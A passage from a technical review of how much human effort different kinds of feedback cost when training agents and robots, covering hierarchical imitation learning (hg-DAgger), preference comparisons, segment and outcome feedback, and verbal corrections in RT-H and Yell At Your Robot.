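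The proof also makes simplifying assumptions. The lists of candidates are finite and include the expert's policy. The flat learner chooses from exactly the same combinations of plans and movements as hg-DAgger, but without information about how they divide into subtasks.

The flat learner's expert also has to label every movement of a failed attempt, which may be inefficient. In *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, Li and Zhang (2024) analysed Stagger, a flat learner that has the expert label one randomly chosen state per attempt and updates its policy before the next. When the expert labels a whole attempt at once, all the labels concern the same version of the policy, which according to Li and Zhang can multiply the number of labels needed by the length of the attempt.

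In Li and Zhang's experiments, Stagger learned four simulated control tasks with attempts of 1,000 steps. On several of them, it matched or beat behaviour cloning with half as many labels. The expert was a trained network, which can label an isolated state as easily as any other. A person might need to see what led up to that state, so Li and Zhang allow for each label taking more effort.

Some of the saving in Le and colleagues' ratio may therefore come from labelling fewer states, rather than from using subgoals. A flat learner that chose well which states to have labelled would be a stronger baseline than the one in the theorem. But we can't simply replace the flat learner's 100 labels with one, because labelling a single state at random will often miss the mistake.

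### Sixteen rooms and some lava

Le and colleagues tested their methods in mazes with a four-by-four grid of rooms and doors in different places each time. The agent sees the maze from above and has to reach a yellow square within 100 steps without touching lava. It has five subgoals: go to the next room north, south, east or west, or go to the target. A typical attempt takes 10 to 12 subgoals of about five steps each. For 11 subgoals, the formula gives 27/55, or about half the expert effort of flat learning.

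The agent trained on 1,000 mazes and was tested on others. With hg-DAgger, its success rate approached 100% in fewer than 1,000 attempts, a result based on five runs. Both hg-DAgger and a hierarchical version of behaviour cloning beat their flat counterparts. For the same expert effort, hg-DAgger also did considerably better than the other imitation methods. The expert provided most of the movement labels early on, then mostly labelled subgoals once the motor policies could reliably get through a door.

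The expert in this experiment was a program. The mazes are small enough for value iteration, a standard planning method, to calculate the best move from every square. The result supports the accounting, since the program's labels always require exactly the effort the formula assumes. But it gives no evidence about how long a person would take to provide the same labels, or how often they would be wrong.

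### Leaving the movements to Q-learning

In Le and colleagues' hybrid method, the expert labels only subgoals, and the agent learns the movements by Q-learning. Each motor policy gets its own reward: 1 for reaching its subgoal, −1 for ending without reaching it, and a small penalty for every other step to discourage delay. Someone has to supply tests for whether a subtask has ended and whether it succeeded. In the maze, these tests simply check whether the agent has stepped through the right door, stepped through a wrong one or touched lava.

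The expert inspects each attempt and, if it failed, labels its subgoals, as in hg-DAgger. The labels train the high-level policy and determine which experience the motor policies may learn from. Each motor policy has a memory of past movements. After a failed attempt, the program stores the movements made before the first wrong subgoal and discards the rest. For example, if a robot wrongly headed for the stairs, the program discards its movements from that point on.

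The hybrid needs no movement labels, but in the maze it needed more subgoal labels than hg-DAgger. The expert labels subgoals whenever an attempt fails, whatever the reason. The agent learns movements slowly through Q-learning, so early attempts often failed even when it had chosen the right subgoals, and the expert had to confirm the same correct plan repeatedly. The number of labels levelled off once the agent began to pass inspection. Le and colleagues recommend the hybrid for tasks where movement labels are unavailable or take more effort than subgoal labels.

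Le and colleagues compared the hybrid with *h-DQN*, a hierarchical agent by Kulkarni and colleagues (2016) that learns both levels from reward, without an expert. In the maze, h-DQN never earned any reward. Even when Le and colleagues guided it along the first half of the best route, its success rate levelled off at 30%. The hybrid had no such guidance and quickly overtook it.

### Montezuma's Revenge

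The second test was the first room of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player has to fetch a key and open a door. This takes more than 200 moves, and the game gives points only for the key and the door. Le and colleagues chose four subgoals:

- go to the bottom of the stairs on the right;
- get the key;
- return to the stairs;
- open the door.

The agent had only one life per attempt, because otherwise it could take the key, die and reappear at the start, which is much quicker than walking back.

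In 100 runs, the hybrid learned the first two subgoals 89 times and the first three 81 times. In almost half the runs, it failed to learn the fourth and longest subgoal within the limit of 4 million frames. In the ten best runs, it learned to finish the room in fewer than 2 million frames. h-DQN never learned to fetch the key, although Le and colleagues had simplified its task by giving it only the first two subgoals. It often pursued subgoals at the wrong time, which filled its memories with useless experience.

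This comparison is rather one-sided, because the hybrid's expert knew the order of the subgoals and h-DQN had to discover it. The experiment shows how useful a correct plan is to an agent that explores by trial and error. It is weaker evidence about expert effort, because in none of the methods compared does the expert label movements.

The labels also took hardly any human effort. The hybrid made roughly one request for subgoal labels per attempt, and six of the 100 runs used more than 20,000 labels. But the order of the subgoals never changes, so a person has to give it only once, and a program can supply every later label. Another program detected when the agent had reached a subgoal by checking whether at least 30% of the pixels in a small box around the landmark had changed. The person needed to understand the room but did not have to be able to play the game.

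In their 2019 survey, Zhang and colleagues describe the hybrid as an agent that learns to choose goals from human guidance, and call it perhaps the most exciting result of its kind. The method allows this, but in the experiments people designed the subgoals and programs did the labelling.

### People with a mouse

In *Active Hierarchical Imitation and Reinforcement Learning*, Niu and Gu (2020) let people choose the subgoals. Five participants guided a simulated four-legged robot through mazes by pointing with a mouse to where it should go next. The robot had already learned to walk to nearby positions. Each participant taught three versions of the agent, with 100 attempts for each.

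The best version discarded some labels from failed attempts. It always dropped the last label before the failure, dropped the one before that about 37% of the time, and dropped earlier ones less often. Its success rate passed 60% within 100 attempts, and participants found it less tiring to teach than plain DAgger. Another version started its attempts where several copies of the policy disagreed most. It did worse than plain DAgger and needed more labels, so asking about the most uncertain situations isn't always a good use of a person's time.

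The study shows that people can label subgoals quickly enough to train a high-level policy. It can't show how much effort this saves, because nobody taught the robot by labelling movements for comparison.

### Correcting failures on physical robots

More recent robotics work has tested another part of Le and colleagues' idea, concentrating the expert's effort on what the robot gets wrong. *I3L* (2026) provides the most direct comparison, using eight tasks in which robots move around and handle objects. The base policies succeeded 25.6% of the time on average. Adding 100 demonstrations raised that rate by 32.7 percentage points, while adding 100 corrections, collected over four rounds of HG-DAgger, raised it by 68.3 points, to about 94%. The comparison matches the number of added recordings but not the hours worked, and someone had to watch the robot to know when to correct it.

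In *RoboCopilot* (2025), a robot in a toy kitchen had to open a cabinet, take out a tomato, put it in a pot and turn a dial. People operated the robot only after it had failed. For the same number of training attempts, this method took fewer human-operated steps than full demonstrations, and the robot did better on the whole task.

A person can also concentrate on the difficult parts of a task without waiting for the agent to fail. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapping Imitation Learning for Long-horizon Manipulation via Hierarchical Data Collection Space*, divided tasks into short subtasks and recorded each from many starting positions around the object. In two tasks, a robot had to pick bowls, or spoons lying in bowls, off a moving conveyor belt. A policy trained on 25 demonstrations of the whole task and 25 of subtasks beat one trained on 100 of the whole task. The subtask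 recordings were also shorter, at 100 to 120 frames compared with 350 to 450, so the better policy used about a third as many frames in total.

These savings come from dividing up the task and choosing where to help, and the people still supplied every movement themselves. The savings support hg-DAgger's rule of labelling movements only where the motor policy is weak, but they don't show whether labelling subgoals saves effort.

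### The price of a subgoal label

Two studies from 2026 measured how long people took to divide robot recordings into subtasks. Both used the labels to train models that estimate a robot's progress, then used those models to help train the robot's policy.

Cao, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Grana*, had 12 people annotate 100 recordings. These are the average times, with the share of annotations that two reviewers accepted without changes:

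| What people marked | Minutes per minute of video | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Where each subtask ends | 1.1 | 96% |
| Stretches of poor or failed movement | 1.4 | 90% |
| Both | 1.5 | 90% |
| Progress as a number | 2.6 | 76% |

Marking subtasks was the quickest and most reliable of the four, but it still took slightly longer than the video's running time. The time therefore depends on the length of the recording, whereas Le and colleagues' C_HI depends only on the number of subgoals. If an attempt has ten subgoals of ten movements each, and finding and labelling the subgoals takes as long as labelling 50 movements, the ratio rises from 0.30 to 0.70.

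This is probably too pessimistic for hg-DAgger. Cao and colleagues' annotators had to find where each subtask ended, but an agent with a high-level policy records when it chose each subgoal, so the expert only has to judge the choices. Inspecting a subtask can also be quick if the final state shows clearly whether it succeeded. It takes longer when the expert has to watch the movement, for example to check that a robot didn't scrape the table on its way to the cup.

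*ARM* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that subtask labels took longer to produce than progress labels. Five annotators worked on recordings of a two-armed robot folding towels, a task with eight stages. One person could divide 100 samples into stages in an eight-hour shift, taking nearly five minutes per sample. In the same time, one person could label 250 samples by marking only whether the robot was making progress, losing ground or standing still.

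The quicker labels also led to a better policy. With the same method of weighting the training data, the robot succeeded 92.3% of the time with progress labels and 78.5% with stage labels. The progress models also differed in design, so the labels may not explain the whole difference. Still, subgoals are not necessarily the quickest or most useful thing to ask a person to label. They show which stage the learner has reached, but not whether its last few seconds of action helped.

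### Labels written by models

If a program can write the subgoal labels, as in Montezuma's Revenge, people may have almost no labelling to do. In Mao and colleagues' study, a vision-language model divided about 3,000 samples into stages in eight hours, 30 times as many as a person in the same time. *PDRVLA* (2026) describes subtask labels for about 20,000 hours of robot recordings, made partly by a model that processed only 4.4% of the frames. At the speed of Cao and colleagues' annotators, people would need about 22,000 hours to label the same recordings.

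Subgoals written by a model can be nearly as useful as those chosen by people, at least in simple settings. In *SCOPE* (2025), a language model proposed subgoals once for a text-based crafting game, and an agent learned to use them. The subgoals were often hard for people to interpret, but replacing them with carefully designed ones improved the success rate by only 2%. *How Should Agents Read Demonstrations?* (2026) provides weaker evidence. Grouping the steps of a demonstration under subgoals improved a software agent's plans by 4.7 percentage points, but changed the overall result on only four of 85 tasks, improving three and worsening one.

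Agents still need action labels even when subgoals take little expert effort to obtain. *Unsupervised Hierarchical Skill Discovery* (2026) describes a program that finds skills and their order in recordings without action labels, but it needs those labels to learn how to carry the skills out. On a crafting task, agents with the full skill hierarchy were nearly perfect when 300 to 500 recordings had action labels. With fewer labelled recordings, agents that used the basic skills separately tended to do better, because small errors in each skill added up when the hierarchy ran several in a row.

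Model-written subgoals can also break hg-DAgger's assumption that an attempt succeeds if its subgoals are correct and it completes every subtask. *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) tested this for agents that carry out tasks on websites, with subgoals written by the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro. About 21% of the attempts that completed every subgoal still failed the task. An expert using hg-DAgger would reject such an attempt but have no movements to label, because they would find every subgoal correct and every subtask completed.

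The opposite error was more common, with about 40% of successful attempts missing at least one subgoal, often because the agent found another way. These misses would require no extra expert effort under hg-DAgger, because the expert inspects the whole attempt first and leaves a successful one alone. But an agent rewarded for completing each subgoal would learn to avoid the shortcut.

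## Should people judge single steps, longer segments or whole attempts?

Mao and colleagues' annotators worked faster when they marked whether a robot was making progress than when they divided its task into stages. A person who only judges behaviour doesn't have to name subgoals or demonstrate movements. But someone still has to decide whether each judgement covers one movement, a few seconds of behaviour or a whole attempt.

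### From comparisons to rewards

People often find it easier to say which of two attempts is better than to score each one consistently. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents on such choices. A person watches two short clips of the agent and picks the better one, calls them equal or skips the pair. A reward model learns to predict these choices, as in MENTOR, but here it assigns a reward to every step of a clip instead of to a subgoal. Meanwhile, the agent practises maximising the predicted reward, which produces new clips to compare.

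The prediction uses the same formula as MENTOR's, known as the Bradley-Terry model, but with the rewards in each clip added up. If R_A and R_B are the totals for clips A and B, then

P(the person prefers A) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B))

Suppose each clip shows three steps of the office robot's trip. The reward model assigns rewards of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.7 to the steps in clip A, for a total of 2.0, and 0.4, 0.3 and −0.2 to those in clip B, for a total of 0.5. These totals give a predicted probability of 82% that the person prefers A.

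The person picks B because the robot scraped a door frame at the second step of clip A. If the model stores a separate reward for each step, this answer lowers all three rewards in A by the same amount and raises all three in B. The answer doesn't identify the bad step, so the model can learn which one it was only from other comparisons, such as one in which the robot drives down the same corridor without scraping anything.

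Even many comparisons may not show which steps deserve the reward. For example, step rewards of 2, 0 and 0 have the same total as 0, 0 and 2, so they predict the same choice. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a partial remedy. People also record the reason for each choice, and the model learns to predict both the choice and the reason.

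Judging segments lets a person cover many steps quickly. Christiano and colleagues' contractors took three to five seconds to answer a typical question. The office robot makes ten decisions a second, so two clips of two seconds each contain 40 decisions, and a person who answers in four seconds spends a tenth of a second per decision.

With 700 comparisons from people as their only source of reward, the agents did nearly as well on eight simulated robot tasks as agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. The researchers also used 900 comparisons, made in less than an hour, to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. The timing of the comparisons also mattered. When they all came from the start of training, an agent playing the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so its rallies went on indefinitely.

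### How long should a clip be?

Christiano and colleagues found that longer clips were much more helpful per clip but much less helpful per frame. People needed a while just to understand the situation in very short clips, while the time they took to judge longer ones grew roughly in proportion to clip length. The researchers tried to use the shortest clips for which judging time was still proportional to length, and settled on one to two seconds.

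*Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that a single frame can be easier to judge than a full video. But Christiano and colleagues found only a small difference in judging speed, and clips were far more informative. In their test with simulated robots, where a program did the judging, single frames would have needed many more comparisons to get the same results.

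In earlier experiments by Akrour and colleagues, people compared whole attempts. Christiano and colleagues had people compare clips instead, and collected about 100 times as many comparisons in less than ten times as much human time. The tasks were different, so this shows only that a clip takes much less time to judge than a whole attempt.

Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, worked out why a middle length might be best. They assume that a person judges both what happens in a clip and how promising the situation looks at the end. For example, a robot moving towards the elevator seems better than one moving away, even if their average distance from it is the same. The person's guess about what happens next may be wrong by up to ν. If clips have L steps and the person watches N steps in total, the error in estimating how good the policy is stays below

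(1/(1 − γ)) √(L log(2/δ) / N) + γ^(L−1) ν

with probability 1 − δ, where γ is the discount factor. The first term grows with L, because the same viewing time covers fewer clips. The second shrinks, because the guess concerns a more distant and more heavily discounted future.

If γ is 0.9, ν is 2 and δ is 0.05, the best clip length is about 23 steps for a person who watches 10,000 steps in total, and about 31 for a person who watches 40,000. In a test with a simulated running robot, the best length also grew with the number of steps the judge could see.

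Assmus and colleagues then compared their method with three others that also learn from whole attempts without a reward model. On the longest versions of three simulated robot tasks, at least one of the three clip lengths they tried did better than all the other methods. However, the judge was a program that answered each question 50 times, which let the learner estimate how strong each preference was. The program also had access to the reward the agent earned after the clip ended. Short clips might help less with a human judge, who would have to guess what happened next.

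### A thumbs-up for each part

A person can also judge one attempt by itself, either as a whole or in parts. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (Du, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) divides attempts of H steps into m equal parts and compares giving each part a thumbs-up or thumbs-down with giving it a number equal to its total reward plus some noise.

With thumbs, their bound on regret contains the factor

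exp(H · r_max / 2m)

where r_max is the largest reward or penalty for one step. If H · r_max is 20, the factor is about 22,000 for one thumb per attempt, 148 for two and 7 for five. Du and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can avoid exponential growth of almost this size.

Splitting an attempt into parts can make thumbs-up ratings more informative because the probability of a thumbs-up follows an S-shaped curve, which is nearly flat at both ends. Attempts with total rewards of 10 and 15 would both get a thumbs-up more than 99.99% of the time, so the learner could hardly tell them apart. If each attempt is split into five equal parts, the rewards per part are 2 and 3, and the probabilities of a thumbs-up are 88% and 95%, which are easier to distinguish. Numerical totals don't flatten out this way, and splitting attempts into more parts hardly helps when people give totals. Comparisons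 flatten out only when one clip is far better than the other, so choosing clips of similar quality keeps the answers informative.

*Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (2026) extends these results to larger problems in which the reward is a weighted sum of known features. With thumbs-up or thumbs-down feedback, dividing an attempt into segments of equal length gives the lowest bound on regret, though this may only reflect a limitation of the analysis. Real subtasks usually differ in length, so equal segments would often cut across the subgoals that make an attempt easy to judge. The office robot, for example, takes much longer to cross the lobby than to press a button.

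### Comparing skills instead of movements

*Skill Preferences* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2021) keeps the formula for comparing clips but replaces the movements in it with skills. Each clip's total is then the sum of the rewards for using skill z in state s. If a skill lasts ten movements, a clip of five skills covers 50 movements, but the learner has to divide the credit among only five choices. MENTOR goes further by having people compare single subgoals, so the learner doesn't have to divide the credit.

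The program extracted the skills from 601 expert recordings of a simulated robot arm in a kitchen and 601 recordings of random movement. The teacher labelled 120 recordings as useful or noisy. A classifier trained on these labels rated the recordings, and the program gave more weight to those with high ratings when it extracted the skills. The agent then practised choosing skills, while the teacher compared clips of the results.

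The tests covered six tasks of one to three subtasks, such as opening a microwave and moving a kettle. On five of them, the method eventually did as well as an agent that had only expert recordings and the true reward. An agent that learned from comparisons of single movements could not solve most of the tasks, even after copying the expert recordings.

A program also acted as the teacher in this experiment. It preferred clips in which the robot's state moved closer to the finished state, and its labels for the recordings only had to separate expert behaviour from random movement. The experiment changed both the agent's actions and the unit that the teacher judged. Nachum and colleagues' experiments suggest that good skills help an agent explore, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the comparisons.

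### Tokens, phrases and whole responses

A language model's smallest action is choosing the next *token*, a short piece of text that averages about three quarters of an English word. Larger units include phrases, steps of reasoning, turns in a conversation and whole tasks. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two complete responses to the same prompt. A reward model learns from these choices to score responses, and the language model then learns to get higher scores without moving too far from its earlier behaviour.

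The person makes one choice about hundreds of tokens. Chai, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *MA-RLHF*, left this part unchanged but grouped the tokens into *macro actions* during reinforcement learning. In a response of 200 tokens, groups of five reduce the number of units that share the credit from 200 to 40. The learner estimates one value and one advantage for each group, and raises or lowers the probability of the whole group:

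π(group | earlier text) = the product of the probabilities of its tokens

Chai and colleagues tried ending a group of tokens after a fixed number, after a random number, at the end of a grammatical phrase, or where the next token would be harder to predict. Fixed lengths worked best. Using groups of one token is the same as the standard method, while making the group as long as the response treats it as a single decision.

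The new method trained to the standard method's final performance 1.7 to 2 times as fast, and then kept improving. Its gains were up to 30% for summaries and computer code, 18% for dialogue and 8% for answering questions. The model still generates one token at a time, so it doesn't commit to a phrase in advance as a robot commits to a chunk of movements. The improvement therefore seems to come from assigning credit better, without more detailed judgements from people.

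Judging smaller pieces can help too, especially when responses are long. Assmus and colleagues trained a language model to write less toxic text by comparing either single sentences or whole responses. With responses of up to 64 tokens, comparing sentences worked about as well as the better of two methods that compared whole responses. As the limit rose to 256 tokens, learning became faster with sentences and slower with whole responses, although the total amount of text judged stayed the same. However, the judge was an automatic toxicity detector rather than a person. Toxicity is also unusually easy to judge one sentence at a time, whereas a sentence in an argument may make sense only in context.

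### Checking the reasoning or the answer

When a language model solves a mathematics problem, a person can check each step of its reasoning (*process supervision*) or only the final answer (*outcome supervision*). Checking each step takes more work, but it can locate the first mistake and catch a solution that reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) cites Uesato and colleagues (2022) and Lightman and colleagues (2023) for the second advantage.

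Lightman and colleagues had people mark whether each step of a solution was correct, and trained a second model, a verifier, to predict these marks. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) estimates the improvement over verifiers trained only on final answers at about 8%. This result concerns how well a verifier recognises good solutions, so it doesn't settle whether an agent learning through practice needs a reward for every step.

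### When outcomes are almost enough

Jia and colleagues proved that outcomes can be nearly as informative as step rewards when an agent learns from recordings. Their method estimates a reward for each step so that the rewards in each recording add up to that recording's known total. The agent can then use these estimates as if someone had supplied them.

Errors in the estimates can cancel and leave the total right. For example, the estimates might be 1 too high before the robot reaches the lobby and 1 too low afterwards. Jia and colleagues showed that this does little harm if the robot passes through the lobby often and by different routes. If the error before the lobby varied from route to route, some combinations of a first and second half would have the wrong total, which would show up in the data. If the error is always the same, it also cancels for any new policy that passes through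 the lobby.

This argument requires recordings that cover the situations a better policy would reach. Jia and colleagues measure coverage by how many times more often the new policy takes an action in a given state than the recorded policy did. Suppose a task has 20 steps with two actions each, and both actions lead to the same next state. If the recorded policy chose at random and the best policy always chooses the first action, the ratio is 2 at each step but 2^20, or about a million, for the whole sequence. Earlier analyses of learning from outcomes often depended on the whole-sequence ratio, while theirs depends only on the per-step ratio.

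This advantage mostly disappears for language models. Their state is all the text so far, so two different beginnings never lead to the same state, and by the last token the two ratios are the same. The theorem fits robots better because a robot can reach the lobby by many routes.

In *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Ren and Xie (2026) calculated how many more recordings a learner needs when it knows only the total reward for each attempt. For a task with H steps, coming within ε of the best policy's expected reward takes on the order of H³/ε² recordings in the worst case if every step has a reward, and H⁴/ε² if only the total is known. For a task of 100 steps, that could mean 100 times as many recordings.

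In these worst cases, judging every step reduces the number of attempts needed but not the number of judgements. A recording with step rewards needs H judgements, so H³/ε² recordings need H⁴/ε² judgements, the same number as when whole attempts are judged. A person may find a single step quicker to judge than a whole attempt, or much harder if its effect only becomes clear later.

Ren and Xie found that comparisons of whole attempts have the same dependence on H, apart from constants that come from the comparison formula. Those constants can be large. In Jia and colleagues' analysis, the error bound grows with exp(2V), where V is the highest possible total reward, because the Bradley-Terry curve flattens at its ends, as the curve for thumbs does.

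### When outcomes reveal almost nothing

All these results assume that the total is a sum, so that an attempt with one mistake scores almost as well as a perfect one. Many tasks have only success or failure. Imagine a lock with 20 switches that opens only when every switch is in the right position. The learner's progress depends heavily on what it finds out after each attempt:

| Feedback after each attempt | Attempts that are always enough to learn the setting |
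|---|---|
| Whether the lock opened | 1,048,575 |
| Whether each group of five switches is right | 31 |
| How many switches are right | 20 |
| Whether each switch is right | 1 |

If the learner is told how many switches are correct, it can change one switch at a time and see whether the number rises or falls, so it can learn as much from 20 totals as from 20 separate marks. If it is told only whether the lock opened, the lock stays shut on nearly every attempt and the learner finds out little. Marking each of four groups of five switches avoids most of this difficulty, because every attempt tests all four groups at once and each group has only 32 possible settings.

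Ren and Xie proved that no algorithm can avoid the problem when learning from recorded attempts. If all 20 steps of a task must succeed, a learner may need at least 262,000 recordings to guarantee an average success rate within one eighth of the best. The number doubles with each further step, even when the recordings cover every action well. Real tasks are usually easier, because a robot can pick up a part it has dropped and try again.

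Learning from outcomes alone can be hard even in short tasks. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) constructs a two-step task in which the reward is a nonlinear function of d hidden numbers. A learner that sees only the total reward needs a number of attempts that grows exponentially with d, whereas the number grows only with d² if the learner sees a reward for each step. The paper also proves that learning from outcomes can be efficient under broader conditions, provided the agent learns its reward and value estimates together. An agent that first fits a reward model and then uses it to guide exploration can get stuck making attempts that never reveal the model's mistakes.

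### Credit for single turns

A language model agent acts in *turns*, in each of which it writes a message or a command and receives the result. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that proposes a change to a program, runs tests, reads the error messages and tries again. Researchers can later train the model on the successful and failed attempts. If an attempt takes 20 turns and the tests still fail, the outcome alone does not show which turn caused the failure. The error messages are more specific, but Tayal and colleagues note that a model can receive an accurate message and still misidentify the cause.

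Extra attempts by the agent can replace some of the missing judgements. The program returns to the point before a turn, has the agent try to finish the task several times, and counts the successes. It then does the same from the point after the turn. If five out of ten attempts succeed from before the turn and two out of ten from after it, the turn's estimated advantage is −0.3. PACT looks for a drop in estimated progress for a similar purpose.

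Jia and colleagues proved that accurate advantages, used as step rewards, lead to the same best policy as the true reward. Using Q-values instead can lead to a worse policy, because adding them up counts the same future reward more than once. Suppose one route earns 1 point at the first step and 0 at the second, while another earns 0 and then 0.8. The Q-values are 1 and 0 on the first route and 0.8 and 0.8 on the second, so their totals of 1 and 1.6 make the second route look better. If the agent originally chose between the routes at random, its first-step advantages are +0.1 and −0.1, which rank the routes correctly.

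If an attempt has 20 turns and the method runs ten new attempts from each, assigning credit within that one attempt takes about 200 extra attempts. That may be practical for a program that can restore earlier files and run tests automatically. With a physical robot, someone would have to put every object back in place before each attempt, and it could easily be quicker for a person to watch the recording and point out the mistake.

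## Do verbal corrections teach robots more efficiently than taking over the controls?

A person who sees a robot making a mistake can correct it immediately. They can take over the controls and supply every displacement of the arm, or they can say "move left" and let the robot's own motor policy carry out the movement. Speaking is easier for most people than operating a robot arm, but the robot doesn't necessarily learn more from it. Belkhale and colleagues compared the two directly with RT-H, and verbal corrections worked much better. The comparison has several weaknesses, though, and other studies suggest that verbal corrections work only under certain conditions.

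### Language as the link between levels

A spoken correction can change a robot's behaviour only if some part of its policy takes words as input. Jiang, Gu and colleagues (2019) built an early two-level system with such a policy in *Language as an Abstraction for Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning*. A motor policy learned to follow written instructions for rearranging objects in a simulated scene. A high-level policy then learned longer tasks, such as sorting the objects, by choosing which instruction to give next. Both policies learned from reward, without human corrections.

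Language now links the levels in many robots built on VLAs. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey, describes two-level policies in which the high level sends the low level a subtask in words or a short motion command. It can also send a path drawn on the image or a picture of the goal. Unlike RT-H's motor policy, the low-level policy in the survey's formula never receives the original instruction, so it depends entirely on what the high level sends.

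*What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (2026) describes the same arrangement in terms of options. Each command is an option, the VLA is the option's policy, and the high-level model picks another command when a stopping condition is met. The high-level model is slow, so it runs much less often than the VLA.

The wording matters more in these robots than in Andreas and colleagues' policy sketches, where the names of subtasks were arbitrary. When Belkhale and colleagues replaced each of RT-H's phrases with a number that stood for the same motion, success fell considerably. "Move arm forward" and "move arm forward and left" share most of their words and most of their movement, but arbitrary numbers don't reflect that similarity. Shi, Hu and colleagues (2024) also got worse results in *Yell At Your Robot* when they replaced their robot's 1,054 commands with numbers.

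### RT-H: correcting a phrase

RT-H needs a phrase for every moment of its 100,000 demonstrations. People were unreliable at writing these phrases because they misplaced the change from one motion to the next, or misjudged the robot's direction because of the camera angle. Belkhale and colleagues instead had a program derive the phrases from the robot's recorded movements. Each movement has nine components: three for the arm's position, three for its rotation, two for the base and one for the gripper. The program drops the small components and names the rest in order of size. If the arm is moving mostly forward while the gripper starts to close, the phrase is "move arm forward and close gripper". This produced more than 2,500 phrases.

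To correct the robot, a person presses a key and types a phrase, or uses a shortcut for a common one. The phrase replaces the one RT-H predicted, and the motor policy turns it into a movement that suits the scene. "Move arm left" places an oatmeal packet above a bowl in one task and fits a lid onto a jar in another. The screen can also display the predicted phrase, which makes the person less likely to correct the wrong thing. At regular intervals the person can enter a new phrase, keep the current one or let the robot continue alone.

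Afterwards, Belkhale and colleagues retrain only the prediction of phrases, using the images and corrections from successful attempts. The motor policy can already carry out the phrases, so the robot only has to learn when to choose them. The demonstrations outnumber the corrections by about 300 to one, so each correction appears in training about 50 times as often as each demonstration example. A single network predicts both phrases and movements, so training also includes the original movement data to keep the motor predictions from getting worse.

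### Thirty episodes per task

The comparison covered eight kitchen tasks, such as opening a jar of pistachios and pulling a napkin out of a dispenser. For each task, operators recorded 30 episodes in which they corrected RT-H with phrases and 30 in which they corrected RT-2 by teleoperation with virtual-reality equipment. RT-2 has the same architecture but no hierarchy, so it goes straight from the instruction to the movement. Both sets left out failed episodes.

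| Starting policy | What the policy learned from | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-H | Corrected phrases | 40% | 63% |
| RT-H | Corrected phrases and the movements that followed them | 40% | 49% |
| RT-2 | Teleoperated movements | 25% | 13% |

Each policy had ten attempts per task, or 80 in all. RT-H's improvement therefore amounts to about 18 more successes, and RT-2's decline to about ten fewer. The improvement is too large to attribute to chance, but chance could account for a fair amount of the decline.

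The two policies also started with different success rates. Belkhale and colleagues collected each set of corrections on the policy they meant to improve, which makes sense because RT-H and RT-2 make different mistakes. For this reason, they compare the changes in success rather than the final rates. But a policy that starts at 40% may be easier to improve than one that starts at 25%. They also did not test correcting RT-H itself by teleoperation, which would be needed to separate the effect of words from the effect of the hierarchy.

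The movements in the middle row came from RT-H's own motor policy as it responded to the phrases, so that row isn't that test. Training on them taught the robot to copy its own weaknesses. After grasping a jar lid, for example, it almost stopped moving, because the recorded movements at that point were small. The result supports retraining only the choice of phrase, but it doesn't show what a person's movements would have taught the robot.

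Belkhale and colleagues suspect that RT-2 declined because the teleoperated movements were too unlike its training data, whereas RT-H's corrected movements came from the policy itself. They also mention the small amount of data and the single round of correction. Takeovers did much better over four rounds in the I3L study, and HIL-SERL and π*0.6 don't rely on copying alone. RT-2's decline is therefore much stronger evidence against copying one small round of takeovers than against takeovers in general.

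The study also didn't measure the operators' time. Both methods used the same number of episodes, but an episode with typed corrections could take longer. If the operator types "move arm left" and the arm overshoots the bowl, they have to type another phrase and wait again. Belkhale and colleagues say this can make typed corrections slower than teleoperation, though rarely on tasks close to the training data. RT-H therefore learned more per episode, but it is unclear whether it learned more per hour of human work.

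Phrase corrections made performance worse on one of the eight tasks. The robot often grasped the oatmeal packet but then got stuck predicting "close gripper", probably because that phrase was too common among the corrections. This was easy to diagnose because the predicted phrase was visible on the screen, which it wouldn't be with a policy that outputs only movements. Belkhale and colleagues suggest that "move arm up" as a follow-up correction would fix the problem.

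### Yell At Your Robot: spoken corrections to the plan

Shi and colleagues used a two-armed robot for three longer tasks: packing three items into a small plastic bag, making trail mix, and wiping gummy bears off a plate. Every four seconds, a high-level policy uses the last few seconds of images to select a command from those in its training data. A motor policy trained on teleoperated demonstrations carries out the command.

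To correct the robot, a person says "stop" and then gives a command. RT-H's phrases describe only directions, rotations and the gripper, but these commands can be as specific as "use the sponge to open the bag wider". The person's command, l_user, temporarily replaces the high-level policy's command, l_H:

- during a correction, the robot acts according to π_L(a | o, l_user);
- at all other times, it acts according to π_L(a | o, l_H).

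The program stores each correction with the images that led up to it. It also saves the two seconds before the interruption, because people take time to react. After n rounds of corrections, Shi and colleagues update the high-level policy:

π_H^(n+1) = π_H^(n), retrained on D ∪ D_corr^(1) ∪ … ∪ D_corr^(n)

D is the original set of recordings, and D_corr^(i) contains the corrections from round i. Training makes the high-level policy more likely to give the recorded command for similar images. If a person said "open the gripper wider" just before a second attempt at a grasp, the policy learns to give that command itself. Shi and colleagues describe this as HG-DAgger with commands instead of movements as the corrections. The motor policy stays frozen.

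The table gives success rates for successive stages of each task, followed by the improvement over the base policy in percentage points.

| Task and stages | No hierarchy | Base policy | Gain while a person corrects | Gain after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packing one, two and three items | 25%, 0%, 0% | 65%, 20%, 0% | 25 to 50 | 20 to 45 |
| Adding one, two and three ingredients | 60%, 20%, 5% | 55%, 35%, 20% | 30 to 45 | 15 to 20 |
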